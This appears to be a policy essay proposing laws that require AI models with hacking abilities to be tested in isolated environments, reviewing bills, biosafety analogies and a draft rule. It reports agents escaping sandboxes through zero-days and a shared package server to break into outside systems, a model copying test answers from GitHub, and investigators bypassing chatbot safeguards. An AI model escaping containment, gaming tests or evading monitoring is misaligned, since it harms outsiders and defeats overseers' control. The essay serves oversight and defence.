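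Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wants safeguards for risky uses of AI that happen out of public view. These safeguards would also cover tests of unreleased models. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published a letter asking Congress to examine whether testing needs stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight (*Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, 2026).

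The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a useful checklist for any such rule. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that a rule should:

- target only development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- hardly slow the spread of existing AI;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared danger never arrives;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
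- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

They wrote these criteria with the automation of AI research in mind. An isolation rule would barely affect the spread of existing AI, because it would apply before release, and it would hold careless developers to the same standard as careful ones. But the known break-ins of 2026 did limited damage, so the case for the rule depends on what more capable agents could do. Requiring a licence for every test could also create the kind of regulator they warn about.

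OpenAI calls for safety documentation before training runs continue. It now also requires a safety review before its own models move from research to internal use, and another before release. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, have since proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

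In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, hosting companies and users "to secure the systems they control". A law would need broader wording, because in July UK AISI's agents attacked someone else's project while its own systems stayed secure.

### The bills so far

None of the bills in Congress appears to require an air gap. The table shows how close each comes.

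| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on a test environment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | Reports on AI models, including those used only internally | Officials learn more, but isolation stays optional |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Developers must be able to restrict or shut down their models | Officials could stop a test they knew about |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A public safety framework, confidential reports on internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours | Same as the AI Incident Reporting Act |
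| Stop Rogue AI Act (September) | NIST standards for deploying agents securely, including tamper-proof logs | Voluntary for most organisations |
| Senator Mark Warner's bill | Independent bodies, created by the FTC, to vet companies that sell agents | Depends on what those bodies check |
| Bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A ban on building systems that surpass human cognition and performance | No isolation rule for less capable models |
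| American AI Security Act (November) | NSA review of models before release | Examines the model, probably too late to protect earlier tests |

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government the most direct power. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to limit or disable a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced its break-in (Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026)). Even if the bill had been law that week, officials would not have known which company to order to stop, because OpenAI itself did not know until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

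The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to write standards and would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). That could influence large developers that sell to the government, though the bill is more about deploying agents than testing them.

No bill in the table appeared to have become law by early December. Any still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Senate may be more receptive. Maggie Hassan, who will chair its homeland security committee, wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation quickly and plans an early hearing on risks to critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

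A federal law could also block the states from acting first. In June, a bipartisan group of House members released a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use (ClearanceJobs' *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Would Reshape AI Regulation* (2026)). A state rule on test sandboxes would probably count as regulating development.

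Neither the existing state laws on frontier developers nor the EU's AI Act requires offline tests, and Britain had not announced a frontier AI bill by September.

### Four ways to write the rule

#### Ban the connection

The simplest law would forbid any network connection between a test environment and the outside world. The legislature or a regulator makes the difficult decision in advance, so an inspector needs only a list of the connections and the results of some attempts to use them. A tester breaks the rule as soon as it opens a connection, so the regulator can act before anyone is harmed.

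This rule is hard to define well. If it covered only direct connections, it would have allowed OpenAI's package server, but extending it to every indirect connection would rule out most outside evaluations, because the evaluators use the model over the internet. Testers can also wrongly believe they are complying, as Irregular's clients did.

#### Ban the harm

The law could instead require testers to keep their agents from affecting outsiders, and let each tester choose its controls. A regulator or court would use the tester's logs and the victim's records to judge whether the tester had complied. The rule would apply whether the agent reached outsiders through a zero-day, a configuration error or a deliberate internet connection, and it would not become outdated as technology changed. It would need to list the forbidden acts, such as breaking into systems, publishing code or contacting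 strangers, because a ban on all outside effects could cover even loading a web page, which sends a request to someone else's server.

The main weakness is that a tester breaks the rule only once the harm has happened, and often nobody notices even then. In the vast majority of Irregular's runs, the models stayed inside the simulation despite the open connection, so those runs would have been lawful. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* estimates that computer security will probably take years to become strong enough to contain AI reliably. If so, a tester with a live connection cannot guarantee that a model will stay inside the simulation, and may treat the fine as a cost of testing.

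#### Approve a safety case first

Under prior approval, the tester submits a safety case and waits for a regulator to accept it. The evidence would include the network settings, the results of attempts to escape, and an analysis of what would happen if each control failed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (including to train) as well as to deploy. A safety case lets a tester justify an unusual design that a fixed rule would forbid.

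*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases back to safety-critical industries. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. But a safety case can be treated as mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a plane with a long service record was safe. UK AISI made a similar mistake when it applied an old judgement about internet access to much more capable models.

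Approval also takes time, and a developer may want to test several checkpoints of a model in a month. The regulator would need staff who can recognise a weak argument. The Federation of American Scientists proposes independent assessors, who could help the regulator do this. The US government already relies on outside assessors when it approves cloud services for its own use.

#### Make the tester pay

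Strict liability would let the tester choose its own controls. A court would decide each claim, and the claimant would mainly have to prove that the agent caused the loss. If the law also made insurance compulsory, an insurer could refuse to cover a tester that had no evidence its sandbox worked. Insurance would also help ensure that a small evaluator could pay claims.

But victims who never learn of a break-in can't make a claim. Insurers might exclude the largest risks, because they have few past losses from which to calculate a premium and one faulty scenario can affect several developers at once. The cost of a typical break-in may also be too small to change the behaviour of a company as rich as OpenAI. Some senators instead want a law that would limit technology companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability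 and State Enforcement* opposes that proposal.

Combining these rules would work better than using any one alone. A ban on live connections suits ordinary tests because an inspector can check compliance before a test starts. Safety cases are worth the delay for testers who say they need an exception. Strict liability can compensate victims when the controls fail.

### What biosafety rules could teach

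American laboratories that handle dangerous germs have worked for decades under rules that tighten as the hazard grows. A manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describes four biosafety levels:

- **Level 1** is for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill. Staff can work at an open bench.
- **Level 2** is for moderate hazards such as salmonella. The laboratory restricts access, and staff use safety cabinets for work that could release droplets into the air.
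- **Level 3** is for germs that can cause serious disease when someone inhales them, such as tuberculosis bacteria. Staff enter through two sets of doors, and air flows into the laboratory from the corridor.
- **Level 4** is for Ebola and similar viruses. Staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets, and the laboratory filters its exhaust air and decontaminates its waste.

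The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the germ, so growing large quantities of an organism can require a higher level than testing a patient's sample. An AI rule could likewise set stricter requirements for a model when it attacks a network with its safeguards off than when the same model answers a quiz.

Unlike the manual, which is guidance, the select-agent rules are law. They cover several dozen germs and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. Congress tightened the rules after the anthrax letters of 2001. A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture before it may possess any of the listed germs or toxins. The agency can inspect the site before granting registration, which lasts up to three years, and can inspect again without notice.

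The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory appoints a responsible official and rehearses its safety, security and emergency plans every year. Some experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to the drugs doctors use against it, need separate approval. Staff must report a theft, loss or release immediately.

A similar scheme for AI would register each organisation that tests models with their safeguards off, inspect its test environment before the first test, and require separate approval for a live internet connection.

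Registration doesn't guarantee safety. In 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample that the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground had sent out as dead. Dugway had been making the same mistake for about a decade. Regulators later required laboratories to validate their methods for killing germs and to check that the methods had worked. Irregular's clients made a similar mistake when they relied on a description of their tests as offline.

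AI models differ from germs in ways that limit the comparison. A laboratory usually knows which germ it is about to handle, but a developer learns how well a model can hack by testing it. An AI rule therefore has to presume that a new model is dangerous until tests show otherwise. Unlike a germ, a model can also find flaws in its containment. OpenAI's agents, for example, found zero-days in the server that was supposed to isolate them. An inspection can therefore become outdated when a better model arrives, even if nobody has changed the sandbox.

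An AI test also may not have a single location as a laboratory does. It may use a model in one country and a simulated network in another, so the registration would have to cover the network configuration and the organisation responsible for it. AI models, unlike germs, are also commercial products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after designating it Critical, so rules based only on the model would either block its release or leave its tests too loosely controlled. A sensible rule would therefore have to consider whether the model's safeguards are on.

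### An illustrative rule

The following draft is an illustration, and no legislature is considering it.

1. **Trigger.** The rule applies to any training run or evaluation in which a model with hacking abilities can use tools while the safeguards of a public product are off or not yet in place. A model has hacking abilities if it performs at least as well as a reference model chosen by the regulator, or if its developer has not yet shown that it performs worse.
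2. **Default.** Agents have no live internet access, either directly or through another service. A physically separate network meets this requirement. Any other environment has to meet the test in clause 3.
3. **Equivalent.** An environment is equivalent to a separate network if it meets all of these conditions:
   - At least two independent layers block outside traffic, so that a single fault cannot open a route.
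   - Agents cannot write to any service that other runs share or that connects to an outside network.
   - Before each run, an automated check from inside the environment confirms that forbidden connections fail and trigger a stop.
   - An outside team has tried to get out of this configuration and failed, using agents at least as capable as the model under test.
   - If the model runs elsewhere, the link to it is outside the agents' control and carries only the model's inputs and outputs.
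4. **Exceptions.** The regulator may approve a live connection for a fixed number of runs. The tester's safety case must show what an offline test would miss, name every destination, include the consent of any site where agents may post material, and provide for live monitoring with an automatic stop.
5. **Failures.** If an agent gets past any layer, the tester stops the run, reports the failure within 72 hours, and repeats the checks in clause 3 before restarting. The tester pays for any harm to outsiders, regardless of fault.

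The trigger is partly based on *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams that proposes tying controls to an agent's permissions because regulators can observe these more easily than its intelligence. A regulator can quickly check whether an agent can run code or reach a network. But a rule based on permissions alone would be too broad, since many harmless coding assistants can run code.

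"Independent" is the hardest word to apply in clause 3, because two filters that rely on the same administrator password can fail together. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a draft scale that could help inspectors. The scale divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network, credentials and logs, and grades the strength of each from 0 to 4. At grade 1, a program inside the sandbox can ignore the restriction. At grade 2, the program can't ignore it, but an operator could change the setting. At grade 3, the core of the operating system enforces the restriction, which can't be reversed once applied.

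The grades describe the type of barrier but do not prove that it works. OpenAI's agents escaped from a container through a Linux flaw, so outside testers should try to break through even a highly graded layer.

#### How it would have worked in 2026

OpenAI's sandbox would have failed clause 3 before the ExploitGym test started, because agents could write to a shared package server connected to the internet. The automated check might not have caught this by itself, since OpenAI's own checks of the rebuilt server on 6 July found no way out. The ban on shared services would have mattered more, because an inspector could have applied it without knowing about the zero-day.

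The Irregular cases are the easiest because trying to connect to an outside address before the run would have revealed the mistake. The rule would bind both the evaluator that ran the environment and the developer that commissioned the test, so neither could rely on the other's description.

UK AISI would have needed an exception for its July exercise, and a regulator might well have granted one, since the institute was the government's expert on these tests. The conditions would still have helped, because they would have required GitHub's consent for agents to post there and live monitoring that could have ended the attack on the open-source project on its first day.

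The trigger also covers OpenAI's incident of 20 September, which happened in training. The company's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By then the agent had already reached the internet. A second independent barrier could have prevented the escape.

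### Objections

#### Offline tests understate ability

This is true of some tests, and a law could make the problem worse if developers used a model's failure in an offline test to justify weaker safeguards. The regulator should therefore treat such failures as inconclusive. A developer that wanted to prove its model was harmless could apply for a connected test under clause 4, so the company that benefits from the extra evidence would pay for it.

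#### Technical mandates age

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that government mandates can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. He was discussing the AI Kill Switch Act, but the same could happen with an isolation rule. Still, several testers in 2026 were well below the minimum in this draft, so meeting it would have been an improvement.

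The draft avoids naming particular products. The outside attempt also becomes harder to withstand as models improve, because the attackers have to use agents at least as capable as the one under test. The regulator would need to update the reference model regularly, or the rule would soon apply to models that pose little danger.

#### Small evaluators would be priced out

Paying outsiders to try to escape the test environment could cost a small evaluator more than the test itself. Shared facilities would help, since many evaluators could use one approved environment. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use as assessors already have secure facilities. Senator Maria Cantwell wants the government, including the national laboratories, to lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. But if the government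 owned the only affordable facility, it could delay evaluators whose findings it disliked, so the law should guarantee access on equal terms.

The objection is harder to answer for openly downloadable models. If these models match Astra's hacking abilities in 2027, the rule would cover students and hobbyists who experiment with them at home, and no regulator could inspect all of those users. A free, ready-made offline range would give them an easy way to comply. Inspectors could then concentrate on organisations that run many agents at once.

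#### Work would move abroad

Evaluators can move abroad more easily than developers, whose data centres take years to build. The law should therefore make developers responsible for their tests wherever they take place, and require proof of compliance before they sell the model in the country. The United States could apply this to most leading developers without waiting for an international agreement, because they are based there.

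Foreign developers that did not sell in that market could still test carelessly. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a sandbox built on UK AISI's testing framework and copied answers from GitHub. An American law might not apply to such a test, which supports the scientists' call for international standards. The US government has shown little interest in such standards. Axios reported in September that US officials were pressing other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to AI.

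#### Isolation does nothing for deployed models

Released models have to work on the internet, so an air gap can't protect people from their misuse. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT while testing them in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk, they needed less than 12 hours with each to get information that could help someone carry out an attack. The draft rule also leaves out models that a developer's own staff use for everyday work, even if those models have internet access.

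Developers cannot keep a product offline if customers use it online, so deployed agents need other controls, such as limited credentials, human approval for risky actions and live monitoring. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring system, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, according to Business Today. Even with monitoring, outsiders depend on someone responding in time. Testers can avoid that risk in most safeguards-off tests by running them offline.
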